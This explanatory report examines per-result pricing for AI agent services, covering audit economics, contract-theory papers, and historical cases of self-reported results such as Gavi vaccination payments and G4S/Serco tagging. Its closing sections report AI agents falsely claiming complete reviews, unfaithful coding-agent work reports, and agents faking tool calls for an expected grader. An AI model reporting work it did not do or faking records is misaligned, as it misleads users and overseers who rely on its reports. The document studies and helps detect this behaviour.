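This is probably the most valuable term for an ordinary buyer. Because it estimates the buyer's actual loss, it should be easier to defend in court than a $99 penalty. But at best it only makes the vendor break even on false claims. If the checks miss a fifth of them, the vendor keeps 20 cents of every dollar it falsely bills, so the contract needs a further term, such as making the vendor pay for the audit. Buyers may also face resistance to extrapolation. Medicare has large bargaining power, but US law still lets its contractors extrapolate only after a sustained or high level of payment errors, or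 after an attempt to educate the doctor or hospital has failed.

### False invoices to the government

Buyers spending US federal money have a much larger penalty available. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a fine that is now more than $14,000 per claim. For a $900 refusal under WISeR, this would lower the minimum audit rate to about 5%, from 100% with only a refund. For a $1 claim, the minimum would be about one in 14,000, though a court might treat a whole monthly invoice as a single claim.

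"Knowingly" here covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A vendor isn't liable under the Act for an honest mistake, but it would be taking a serious risk if it learned that its agent was reporting too many successes and kept billing. The Act also lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of what the government recovers. That should raise $q$ considerably, since a vendor's employees can see internal messages that a buyer can't.

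A private shop gets none of this. It has its contract and ordinary fraud law, which generally requires proof that the vendor knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Suing over 99-cent charges rarely makes sense, so the contract terms matter more.

### Do reputation and renewals do the job already?

Vendors can reply that a customer who feels cheated won't renew. In *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) make a similar theoretical argument about AI agents, though they don't test it. They argue that an agent's past results, client reviews and certifications form a reputation that affects what the next client will pay, so bad work now costs money later.

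The reply fits the same formula, with lost business as the penalty. Suppose the vendor makes a profit of $3,000 a month from the shop and expects to keep its business for another two years, for a total of $72,000. Padding a $10,000 monthly bill by 5% brings in $500. If the shop would leave on discovering the padding, it stops being profitable once the chance of discovery reaches about 0.7% a month. No court would enforce a contractual penalty of $72,000 for a $500 overcharge, so the prospect of renewal may be the strongest deterrent a private buyer has.

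Reputation and the threat of losing a customer only deter overcounting if the buyer finds out. A company that pays a coding agent per repaired bug and runs its own tests will notice bad repairs, so reputation should discipline that vendor fairly well. A shop whose unhappy customers stop replying may notice nothing for years. The photo-booth company learned how many of its billed tickets were unsolved only because a manager read them. The threat is also weak if switching would be expensive for the shop, if the shop is about to leave anyway, or if rival vendors count just as generously.

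Customer support vendors advertise resolution rates that they calculate themselves. A vendor that counts strictly will show a lower rate than a competitor whose agent is equally good but who defines a resolution loosely. Buyers who choose by that rate will favor the competitor, so reputation can make overcounting worse.

### Contract designs for AI services

Three papers from 2026 propose payment schemes specifically for AI work. They deal mostly with hidden effort, particularly providers that secretly send requests to a cheaper model than the buyer wants.

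In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) describe contracts under which the buyer first sees a free but crude signal, then pays for a better evaluation only when the signal justifies it. They tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts with ratings of the answers, using three older OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o). The free signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. The costly evaluation compared the answer with one written by GPT-4 Turbo.

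Under the best contract, the buyer paid three cents for a long answer without further checks. Short answers went to the comparison, and the buyer paid 47 cents for those that won. These terms made GPT-4o the provider's most profitable choice and gave the buyer an expected gain of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than the best contract without the comparison. This calculation assumes that a winning answer is worth $2.

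In a second experiment, on 500 software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark, the buyer ran two tests on the provider's repairs and could pay for eight more. When tests were cheap, the best contract had the buyer pay for the extra tests after both initial tests passed. As tests became more expensive, it was better to pay for the extra ones only after both initial tests failed, and eventually not at all.

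The same paper shows that if a buyer can promise any reward, it can keep inspecting less often and promising more for passing an inspection, until inspection costs almost nothing and the promised payments are absurdly large. There is then no best contract, because the buyer can always reduce its inspection costs further in the same way. Saig and his colleagues consider two restrictions that prevent this: either the buyer can't commit to an inspection rate, or an inspection can only reduce the payment. The second restriction applies to most real audits, so a real buyer can't expect to get its checks almost free.

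Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, look at buyers who can leave whenever they want. They find that paying per success can favour the worse model. Suppose the buyer stops after the first success. The provider receives one payment in any case, and what it cares about is the cost of getting there. A good model that costs $c_H$ per attempt and succeeds with probability $p_H$ needs $c_H/p_H$ on average, and a cheap one needs $c_L/p_L$. The provider prefers the cheap model whenever

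$$\frac{c_L}{p_L} < \frac{c_H}{p_H}$$

On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of AI agents, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61% of a set of coding tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50%, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much overall and about 2.8 times as much per success. This should worry buyers of support agents, because a customer's problem, like a coding task, only has to be solved once. The vendor can save money by using a weaker model that needs several attempts, while the customer spends more time getting the problem solved.

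Their solution is to pay a fixed sum at the end if the record of successes and failures looks at least as likely to have come from the promised model as from the cheap one. The sum must be larger if the good model costs much more or if the two are hard to tell apart. They also give a version for buyers who know only the quality they were promised. The buyer keeps a running score that starts at 1 and multiplies it after every observed result by

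$$1 + \lambda\,(s_0 - s)$$

where $s_0$ is the promised success rate, $s$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the score moves. With a promised rate of 70% and $\lambda = 1$, each success multiplies the score by 0.7 and each failure by 1.7. If only 25 of 50 results are good, the score reaches about 77. If 35 are good, it falls to about 0.01. A buyer who withholds payment when the final score is above 20 will wrongly do so to an honest provider at most 5% of the time, even if the buyer chose when to stop. A real contract could use this rule as it stands, provided that the buyer can observe $s$.

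In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) model a provider that receives a share of the value of its output and chooses both the model and how much text the model may generate. They fitted their theory to small open models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions with known answers. In the theory, the provider should switch to the better model once its share is high enough. For one pair of Llama models on the mathematics questions, the predicted switch was at a share of 37%, and a simple learning program playing the provider switched at 41%.

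Sreenivas and Larson's main model assumes that the buyer sees quality for free. An appendix adds a fixed cost for checking every output, which doesn't change the best share but can make the deal not worth having. They leave random checking to future work, and note that a provider who expects few checks may behave differently.

All three papers let the buyer observe quality. Saig and his colleagues make the buyer pay for a better view of it, Velasevic and colleagues assume a quality signal at every step, and none of the three papers models a vendor that reports its own score. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026), a survey, lists inspecting and monitoring outcomes among the directions that researchers have only partly explored. The papers help a buyer decide what to pay for a result it can check, but a buyer that has only the vendor's count still faces the problem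 Townsend described.

### Work that nobody counts

Even a perfectly honest count can lead to worse service. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study workers with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. A simplified version shows the mechanism. Let $t_1$ be the attention a vendor gives to work that counts towards the bill, $t_2$ the attention it gives to everything else, $\alpha$ the payment per unit of counted work and $C$ the cost of the total. The vendor earns

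$$\alpha\,t_1 - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

The vendor earns $\alpha$ more for each hour it moves from $t_2$ to $t_1$, at no extra cost, so it gains by moving every hour, however small $\alpha$ is.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples are factory workers on piece rates, who may make more goods of lower quality or wear out shared machines, and teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when part of the job can be measured well. The harder it is to measure one duty, the weaker the rewards should be for any other duty that competes with it for attention.

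In customer support, the result counted is usually a conversation that ends without a handover to staff. The count leaves out other useful work, such as telling a customer that she isn't entitled to a refund, passing a difficult case to staff early, or noticing that 30 people this week received cracked kettles from the same warehouse. An audit of the bill can't show whether an agent is neglecting this work, because every result billed may be genuine.

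Paying per result can pull effort away from unbilled work even when the agent is software. Software doesn't get tired, and in a single conversation an agent can warn the warehouse about broken kettles without neglecting anyone. But the vendor has a limited number of engineers, who will tend to work on whatever raises the billable count, and an agent tuned to finish conversations may become reluctant to hand them over. The size of the effect for AI agents has to be measured, since it can't be determined from the theory.

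Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job with strong rewards and the rest in another with weak ones. A shop could pay per result for parcel tracking and password resets, where it can check success in its own systems, and pay a flat fee for complaints. It could also use rules where payment works badly, for example by requiring a handover whenever a customer mentions an injury. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) says his own work moved from models focused narrowly on pay for performance to ones in which firms also rely heavily on tools other than money.

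## What happened when people and firms were paid per reported result?

Governments and aid agencies have paid for self-reported results for decades, and researchers or auditors have sometimes checked the reports afterwards. In four well-documented programmes, covering vaccinations, offender tagging, job training and hospital care, the reports shifted towards whatever paid more. Outright fabrication seems to have been less common than careless counting and self-serving interpretations of the rules.

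### $20 for each extra child

In 2000 the board of Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines in poor countries, decided to reward governments based on their own figures. Gavi paid $20 for each additional child a government reported as immunised, meaning a child under one who had received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Gavi later explained that it used governments' figures because it needed timely data and didn't want to build a second counting system.

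*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared those figures with household surveys, in which interviewers ask mothers about their children's vaccinations and look at the vaccination cards. Up to 2006, 51 countries in the scheme had reported 13.9 million additional children vaccinated. The estimate from the surveys was 7.4 million, with a 95% uncertainty range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. Gavi had paid $290 million. At $20 per child, it would have owed about $150 million based on the survey estimate.

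Six countries overstated their gains by a factor of four and another 10 by more than double, while eight reported too few immunized children, according to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008). In Niger and Mali, official coverage was close to 100%, but coverage measured by surveys was nearer 50%.

Norway's aid agency asked the national statistics office to check this work. Roll-Hansen, Cooper and colleagues (2009), in *Towards universal childhood immunisation*, accepted that the gap was real but disputed the estimated overpayment of $140 million. In a country's first two years, Gavi paid for the number of children the government planned to reach, and only from the third year for the number it reported. Inflated reports in the early years therefore earned nothing, so the overpayment must have been smaller.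 Gavi put it at $30–40 million, using estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF. Those estimates gave 9.5 million additional children, so governments had counted 4.4 million too many even on the figures more favourable to Gavi.

Gavi also objected that surveys depend on mothers' memories. Roll-Hansen and colleagues were not persuaded, because in 16 earlier comparisons mothers' reports understated coverage five times, overstated it seven times and matched it four times. The surveys also tend to miss orphans, who may be less likely to have been vaccinated, so the true gap could be wider.

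### Why Gavi's own audits missed it

Gavi already had an audit. Auditors visited randomly chosen health centres, recounted the paper records and compared their total with the number reported. This should have worked if the problem was addition errors or numbers that increased as they were passed up to the capital. But Lim and colleagues found that countries that did well in the recount tended, if anything, to do worse against the surveys.

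This is probably because a recount only checks whether the total matches the ticks on the clinic's sheet. If a nurse ticked off a child who got no injection, the recount includes that tick like any other. The chance of catching this kind of error ($q$ in the audit formula) was close to zero, as it is when a shop checks a refund by rereading the agent's transcript.

Statistics Norway's researchers visited Uganda, Malawi, Mozambique and Zambia to find out what caused errors in vaccination tally sheets. In Mozambique, some staff had collected all the vaccination cards and counted them before any child saw a nurse, so the tally included children who didn't need the vaccine. Others filled in the sheet from memory at the end of the month. When gas for the refrigerators ran out and vaccine spoiled, staff sometimes hid the waste by reporting injections they hadn't given. Clinics' counts could also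 differ from household surveys even when the clinics counted correctly. Mothers crossed from Mozambique to Malawi for free vaccinations, so Malawian clinics counted children whom a survey of Malawian households would not include.

Clinic staff usually did not know that Gavi paid for results, but they generally heard from their superiors only when the numbers looked too low. The payments therefore put them under pressure to report higher numbers, without anyone having to ask for a false report. The same could easily happen with an AI vendor. If the engineers who adjust the agent investigate every fall in the resolution rate but never a rise, their changes could lead it to over-report resolutions even if it does not know about the 99-cent fee.

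Gavi suspended the payments in December 2008. By March it had lifted the suspension for all but seven countries, according to Gavi's *Update immunisation services support ISS*, which also describes advice to calculate rewards from the WHO and UNICEF estimates. The board found no misuse of funds and accepted that every payment to the countries in question had followed the scheme's design. Similarly, a shop whose contract counts a customer's silence as a solved problem may pay as agreed for problems that were not solved.

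### Evidence that payment was not the whole cause

Controlling for country and year, Lim and colleagues found that the gap between official and survey figures widened after countries joined the scheme. The effect was statistically significant in the sixth and seventh years of participation. This looks more like a gradual drift than a decision to cheat as soon as the money arrived.

A later comparison suggests that the payments were less to blame. Dolan and MacNeil (2017), in *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage*, reasoned that if money caused the inflation, it should be greater for the vaccine Gavi had paid for than for the others. They compared 71 surveys with official figures for children born around 2009 to 2013. Official coverage was higher than survey coverage by a median of 27 percentage points for the vaccine Gavi had paid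 for, and by 26 to 30 points for the other vaccines and doses they checked. The gaps were larger in countries eligible for Gavi's support, but again this was true of every vaccine.

This is good evidence that much of the inflation comes from poor record-keeping, but it doesn't rule out some effect from the payments. Gavi had changed how it paid by then, and clinics usually give the polio vaccine at the same visit, so a false tick for one vaccine probably comes with a false tick for the other. The size of the gap is also doubtful, because Dolan and MacNeil counted only vaccinations recorded on a card, and families lose cards.

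Better records helped in Mozambique. In 2008 the country began to replace its anonymous tally sheets with a more detailed register. Reported vaccinations dropped sharply, and the official figures began to converge with the surveys. Occasional audits had a weaker effect and seem to hold the numbers down for only a few years. Mozambique failed an audit in about 2002 and its official coverage fell to a level consistent with the surveys, but by 2006 it was rising above them again. Pakistan's figures also dropped to the survey level around the time of its audit in 2003, then rose steeply in 2005 and 2006.

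Results from routine recounts elsewhere are mixed. *Assessment of immunization data quality of routine reports in Ho municipality*, a study from Ghana, cites research on 41 low-income countries, almost half of which scored below 80% for the accuracy of their reporting systems. These scores have the same weakness as any check that relies on the clinics' own paper records.

A buyer who pays for inflated reports can still get real results, so the scheme may have been worth having anyway. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* uses household surveys, which governments can't inflate, and estimates that eligibility for Gavi's support raised coverage of the same vaccine by about eight percentage points. But that estimate covers all of Gavi's work, and the payments per child were only about a tenth of it.

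### Tags that nobody was wearing

Courts and prisons in England and Wales can order a person to stay at home at certain hours, usually overnight. A contractor puts a tag on the person's ankle or wrist, and a unit in the home raises an alarm if the tag goes out of range. From 2005, G4S and Serco did this work for the Home Office and later the Ministry of Justice, and they based their bills on figures they supplied themselves. The government paid them £722 million over eight years, according to the National Audit Office's *The Ministry of Justice's electronic monitoring contracts* (2013).

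G4S and Serco charged a monitoring fee for each court order, so they could charge four fees for one person with one tag and four orders. Later contract changes gave the ministry a rebate for part of this. The companies charged from the day after their first visit, even if they had not fitted the tag. After monitoring stopped, they kept charging until a court or prison formally closed the order. Bail orders often had no end date, but the companies' systems required one, so G4S entered the year 2020 and Serco entered the year 3000.

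In one case, a court sent a man on bail to prison in September 2011, and G4S collected its monitoring equipment two days later. The court never sent the paperwork to close the order, although G4S said it had asked four times during 2012. By May 2013 G4S had billed about £3,000 for 612 days without equipment in place. Serco billed for almost five years, a total of about £15,500, for a man it never tagged because the owner of the property had said he wasn't welcome there.

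The companies knew when they had removed each tag, but they kept charging after that date because they read the contract as allowing it until a court closed the order. An assumed resolution is similar, because the company can bill when someone outside the contract stays silent.

The ministry had no count of its own. The Home Office had planned to connect to the companies' databases to check their figures, but it dropped the plan in 2006 because of problems with secure data transfer. Nobody knew how many different people wore tags in any year, and some of the government's answers to Parliament were wrong. The forecast for the replacement programme also used the inflated figures for 2011, according to the National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring infographic* (2017).

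The ministry found the problem largely by chance. While preparing to sign new contracts, it asked the bidders for data and thought the average length of G4S's orders looked odd. G4S couldn't explain it to the ministry's satisfaction, so in 2013 the ministry hired the accounting firm PwC to investigate. PwC put the likely overcharge at tens of millions of pounds, in an audit that cost more than £2 million. The justice secretary, Grayling (2013), told Parliament that the companies had charged for people "who were not in fact being monitored".

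### What the prosecutors could prove

G4S replied that the ministry should have known how G4S billed, because the company had explained its reading of the contract in writing in 2009. It conceded that charging for periods without monitoring was "not appropriate" and offered £23.3 million in credit notes. Serco said it had charged openly, on a genuine interpretation of the contract.

The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud, looked for dishonest billing but couldn't establish it. In *Serious Fraud Office v Serco Geografix Limited*, the judge recorded no evidence that Serco dishonestly charged for non-existent people (Davis, 2019). In *SFO v G4S C&J*, the same judge recorded that investigators did not find sufficient evidence that G4S had dishonestly billed for monitoring that never took place (Davis, 2020). G4S (2020) confirmed that the billing inquiry ended without charges.

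The prosecutors did find a different fraud, in the costs the companies reported. The contracts entitled the government to half of any unexpected savings, so each company had to report its true costs every six months. In May 2012 G4S reported costs of £278.8 million since the start of the contracts, but its internal accounts showed £208.1 million. The company disputed that the whole difference was dishonest, and put the amount it had misreported at £42.8 million. At Serco, a subsidiary charged its parent £500,000 a month for costs that didn't exist, which made the tagging contracts look less profitable than they were.

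According to the Serious Fraud Office's *G4S* and *Serco* pages, G4S's tagging business agreed to pay a £38.5 million penalty and £5.9 million in costs, and Serco's subsidiary agreed to pay a £19.2 million penalty and £3.7 million in costs. Prosecutors also charged five individuals but abandoned both cases, and all five were acquitted.

The ministry did much better in the civil dispute. G4S paid £121.3 million to settle, and Serco agreed to pay £70 million. Those sums include more than £40 million for savings the companies should have shared, so not all of the money was for false charges. But £2 million for an audit is about 1% of the £191 million in settlements and less than 0.3% of what the government had spent on tagging. A much smaller annual audit starting in 2005 would probably have paid for itself.

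The case also shows the limits of relying on penalties for fraud. Investigators spent years on these contracts and still couldn't establish that the billing was dishonest. Both companies could point to a reading of the contract under which the charges were due, and both said the ministry had known about it or should have. A contract clause ending charges on the day the tag comes off would have prevented many of these bills without anyone having to prove intent.

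### Choosing the day to count

Under the Job Training Partnership Act, a US federal programme of the 1980s and 1990s, a local training centre could earn bonuses if enough of its trainees had jobs when it closed their files. The centre could close an employed trainee's file at once, but keep an unemployed trainee's file open for up to 90 days in case they found work.

A centre can choose when to close trainees' files, and so change its score without making a false entry. Suppose the target is 60% and 100 trainees have finished, of whom 55 have jobs. If the centre closes all the files, it scores 55% and misses the bonus. If it holds back the files of 10 unemployed trainees until the next accounting year, it scores 55 out of 90, or 61%. A centre with 80 employed trainees out of 100 has the opposite incentive. It can close 30 more files of unemployed trainees before the year ends, still score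 just over 61%, and start the next year without them.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) tested whether strategic reporting was just harmless bookkeeping and found that it harmed the programme's real purpose. They were concerned that managing the count takes staff time and other resources away from the training. In a later chapter, they caution that earlier research, including their own, relied on federal guidelines, which gave an incomplete and possibly misleading picture of the incentives centres faced in each state.

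AI vendors also control when a conversation ends. When HubSpot changed the start of its 72-hour wait, it changed which conversations count, even though the agent did nothing differently. If a vendor promised a rebate for any month in which it resolved fewer than 60% of requests, it would gain by moving a few unresolved requests into a month that had already missed that target. The shop should set the closing rule in the contract and ask for the date of each conversation's last message and the date it was counted.

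### The same patients, sicker on paper

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed price for each patient according to the diagnosis, whatever the treatment costs. In the 1980s many diagnoses had two codes. Hospitals used the higher-priced code for patients who had complications or were at least 70, and the lower-priced code for everyone else. In 1988 Medicare dropped the age rule because age alone made little difference to costs, and recalculated the prices. Prices for the higher-priced codes rose by 11% on average and those for the lower-priced codes fell by 6%, according to *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

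For example, if a diagnosis paid $5,000 with complications and $3,000 without, average changes would bring those payments to $5,550 and $2,820. The reward for finding a complication would rise from $2,000 to $2,730.

Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, used this reform as a natural experiment. A new price list doesn't make patients sicker, so if more of them moved into the expensive codes where the reward for using them had grown most, the hospitals must have changed how they recorded patients. Dafny found this shift in a 20% sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991, most strongly at for-profit hospitals. It brought hospitals an extra $330–425 million a year. The number of admissions and the intensity of treatment for the affected diagnoses barely changed.

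Some of the recoding may have been honest. Before 1988 a hospital gained nothing by recording a 75-year-old's complications, because a patient that age was already in the higher-paying code. Afterwards it had a reason to record real complications. Dafny's totals show that what hospitals recorded changed with what they were paid for, but not which patients had the wrong code. Hospitals also seem to have spent the extra money on care for patients in general, so it wasn't all wasted.

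Zendesk's newest plan has a similar price gap between back-office tasks and customer issues. A buyer on such a plan should watch the mix of categories as well as the total, especially after a price change.

### How the four cases compare

| Programme | Who counted | Independent measure | Time until someone exposed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Clinics and governments | Household surveys | About 8 years | Payments suspended, with no finding of misuse |
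| Tagging | The contractors | None | 8 years | £191 million in settlements, and criminal penalties only for hidden profits |
| Job training | Training centres | None for the choice of date | About 14 years, from the programme's start in 1983 to early research in 1997 | Bonuses were at stake, but the timing was within the rules |
| Hospitals | Hospitals | Medical files, which hospitals write themselves | 17 years from reform to published study | Dafny's study covers payments, not penalties |

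Detection was slow in every case, even where good evidence existed. Household surveys had been running for years before Lim and colleagues compared them with the figures on which Gavi based its payments. The payer usually had no routine for making the comparison, and its staff may have been reluctant to find that a successful programme was less successful than it looked. A shop that already holds its payment records can make the comparison every month and should not need to wait eight years.

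### What changes when software keeps a log

An AI agent can record every step with the time and the order number, which removes many of the problems in the vaccination case, such as forms running out or being filled in from memory on the last day of the month. Checking is also far cheaper where the result leaves a trace in the buyer's systems. A program can quickly match 10,000 refunds to a payment database, while checking 10,000 vaccinations means sending people to villages.

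A log wouldn't have prevented the tagging dispute. G4S and Serco had records of visits and removals detailed enough that PwC could later count the unmonitored days in individual cases, but the billing rule didn't use them. A log preserves evidence, but somebody still has to decide whether a patient had a complication worth recording, or whether a customer who wrote "fine, whatever" was satisfied.

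The vendor produces the log as well as the bill. The log is useful evidence if it records what the payment system returned, especially when the buyer can compare it with a second copy. If it contains only the agent's statement that the refund went through, checking the bill against it repeats the mistake of Gavi's auditors, who compared the clinics' totals with the clinics' own ticks.

Errors may also be more uniform among AI agents than among clinics. Vaccination counts came from thousands of clinics, each with its own habits, and eight countries even reported too few children. A support vendor may run much the same software for thousands of shops, so one change that makes the agent report success too often could inflate all their bills on the same day. The errors wouldn't cancel out, and a shop that compared its figures with those of another customer of the same vendor would find nothing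 unusual. But the vendor could correct them all with one update, which no health ministry could do for its clinics.

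## How often do AI agents report work they did not do?

AI agents often report work they did not do when the task is long and would be tedious to check. In a September 2026 test of twelve models, agents that had skipped part of a file review failed to tell the user four times out of five. There is much less evidence about short jobs, such as issuing a refund.

Researchers compare an agent's report with either its activity record or the state of the system afterwards. The activity record logs every file the agent opened and every command it ran, and it exposes overclaiming, which is reporting work the agent did not do. The state of the system exposes false successes, which are reported results that did not happen. A refund can be a false success without overclaiming if the agent sent the instruction and the payment system wrongly confirmed it.

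### Files the agents never opened

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested agents on five review jobs, a benchmark they call OverclaimBench. Two jobs involved text (turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs), and three involved code, including a security audit of a billing service. The tools worked, the agents could access all the files, and each job's files fitted within the amount of text that every model can handle at once. The prompt asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review and put no pressure on it to lie.

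Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews because of its security safeguards. That left 1,140 runs.

Smyth and colleagues used a lenient test for whether an agent had opened a file. The agent got credit for the whole file if its tools returned a single line that appeared nowhere else in the job's files, even if a keyword search happened to hit that line. Agents still missed at least one file in 774 runs (67.9%). In 17.8% of the runs that passed this test for every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

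A language model then compared each final report with the list of files the agent had missed. In 409 of the 774 incomplete runs (52.8%), the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. In 213 (27.5%), it didn't mention that the review was incomplete, and in 152 (19.6%), it admitted this. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, which gives their headline figure of 80.4%.

A buyer paying for completed reviews would care about a different share, the share of "complete review" claims that were false. Agents touched every file in 366 runs. Even if they claimed a complete review in all of those runs, 409 of 775 such claims would be false, or about 53%. If they claimed it in fewer of them, the false share would be higher.

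The models differed in how often they finished and in what they did when they hadn't. These are seven of the twelve:

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs: false claim of a full review | Incomplete runs: silent about the gap | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
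| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (text jobs only) | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Of the twelve models, Fable 5 finished the review most often, but when it didn't finish, it usually claimed that it had. Grok-4.6 seldom made an explicit false claim, but mostly didn't mention the work it had left undone. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about an incomplete review than weaker ones.

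The 67.9% is not a general rate of unfinished work, because Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to be demanding after simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports a very similar case from outside the laboratory, described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Anthropic's coding agent 80 files to check and fix. The agent reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full write-up, but it had opened only 11.

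### Did the skipped files matter?

An agent might skip a file because it can tell the file is irrelevant. To test this, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each job and recorded in advance every line an agent would need to see to identify them. They confirmed that a model given only the relevant files could find each defect and stopped reporting it once they removed it.

Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the planted defects, while those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was unfinished.

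Overclaiming is therefore different from failure. An agent that overclaimed still found about four in ten defects, and one that had opened every file still missed a third of them. Under per-result pricing, a vendor earns nothing when its agent admits it hasn't finished, but may get paid when the agent claims it has.

Many agents can hand parts of a job to helper agents, which should make a long review easier to finish. In 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the use of helpers. Requiring helpers increased the share of complete reviews. However, agents still failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews, depending on the model, and this problem got worse for the Claude models.

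### What goes wrong in everyday coding reports

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real work instead of set tasks, using coding-agent sessions that software developers had agreed to publish. One researcher compared the claims in 435 randomly sampled reports with the agents' activity records, and a second verified the judgments. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one "unfaithful" claim, meaning one that the record contradicted or did not support, and 100 of those reports contained more than one.

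This figure is the share of reports with at least one problem, which is much higher than the share of claims that are wrong, because a long report may contain a dozen accurate statements and one wrong count. The sample also comes from public projects with early adopters, so a bank's software department might see a different rate.

To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues turned to a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some fit more than one category:

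| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reports "Done", but it sent the change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | It adds four items to a list of six and reports a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | It states a possible cause of a fault as an established one |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It reports the new version "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of the old one |

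Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when the agent had taken an action, or what that action had changed. Far more often, the agent had done some work but claimed an effect that the work didn't have. In the "Done" case, it had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but then sent the changes to the wrong place. In the kettle example, the agent would send the refund instruction and then tell the customer that she has her money when she doesn't. These shares could be skewed because users may notice a missing effect more easily than a missing action.

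Correcting a false report took a mean of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.57 minutes, and one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the gaps when the user was reading, testing or typing, so they understate how much time the buyer lost. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages during these episodes, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some of this dissatisfaction was probably with the broken software rather than the false report.

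### Comparing the report with the activity record

Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the agent's report and the activity record up to that point, but not what the user said afterwards. It identifies each checkable claim, searches the record for evidence, and returns a judgment with the relevant excerpts.

They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. When they gave the same model the same records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. Their headline score, macro-F1, starts from

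$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of flags that are correct and $R$ the share of unfaithful claims that the detector finds. For unfaithful claims $P$ is 90.93% and $R$ is 86.98%, so $F_1$ is 88.91%. The same calculation for faithful claims gives 97.21%, and the average of the two is 93.06%.

The detector's 87% catch rate would be very good in the audit formula. With a $9 penalty on a $1 claim, the buyer would need to check 11.5% of claims, compared with 10% if every check caught a false claim. False alarms would be a bigger problem than the detector's scores suggest if false claims are rarer in billing than in the test, where those scores imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. If a shop were billed for 10,000 results, 5% of them false, and the detector made errors at the same rates, the detector would catch 435 of the 500 false claims and also flag 213 honest ones.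 About a third of its flags would be wrong, so someone should check each flagged claim before the shop asks for a refund.

The researchers who labelled the claims also designed the detector, and they acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors. A more basic problem for a shop would be that the vendor holds the activity record.

The record also has to be genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR, which evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents had expected a grader to read the transcripts. This was an extreme case, but it is a good reason to have separate software record what the tools returned, in a place the agent can't write to.

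### When the website wrongly confirms the job

A detector that reads the activity record can't help much when the record is misleading. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) created this situation deliberately in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. They gave agents 519 tasks on seven copies of consumer-style websites, once on the normal site and once with something changed. For some tasks, the change was a forged confirmation. The agent submitted a form and received a response indicating success, but the site's database did not change. The researchers scored every run on the database and ignored what the agent reported.

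One of the tasks was to return an item to a shop. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted the return, received the forged confirmation and declared the run finished at the fifth step without checking the order's status. It had completed the same task correctly on the normal site.

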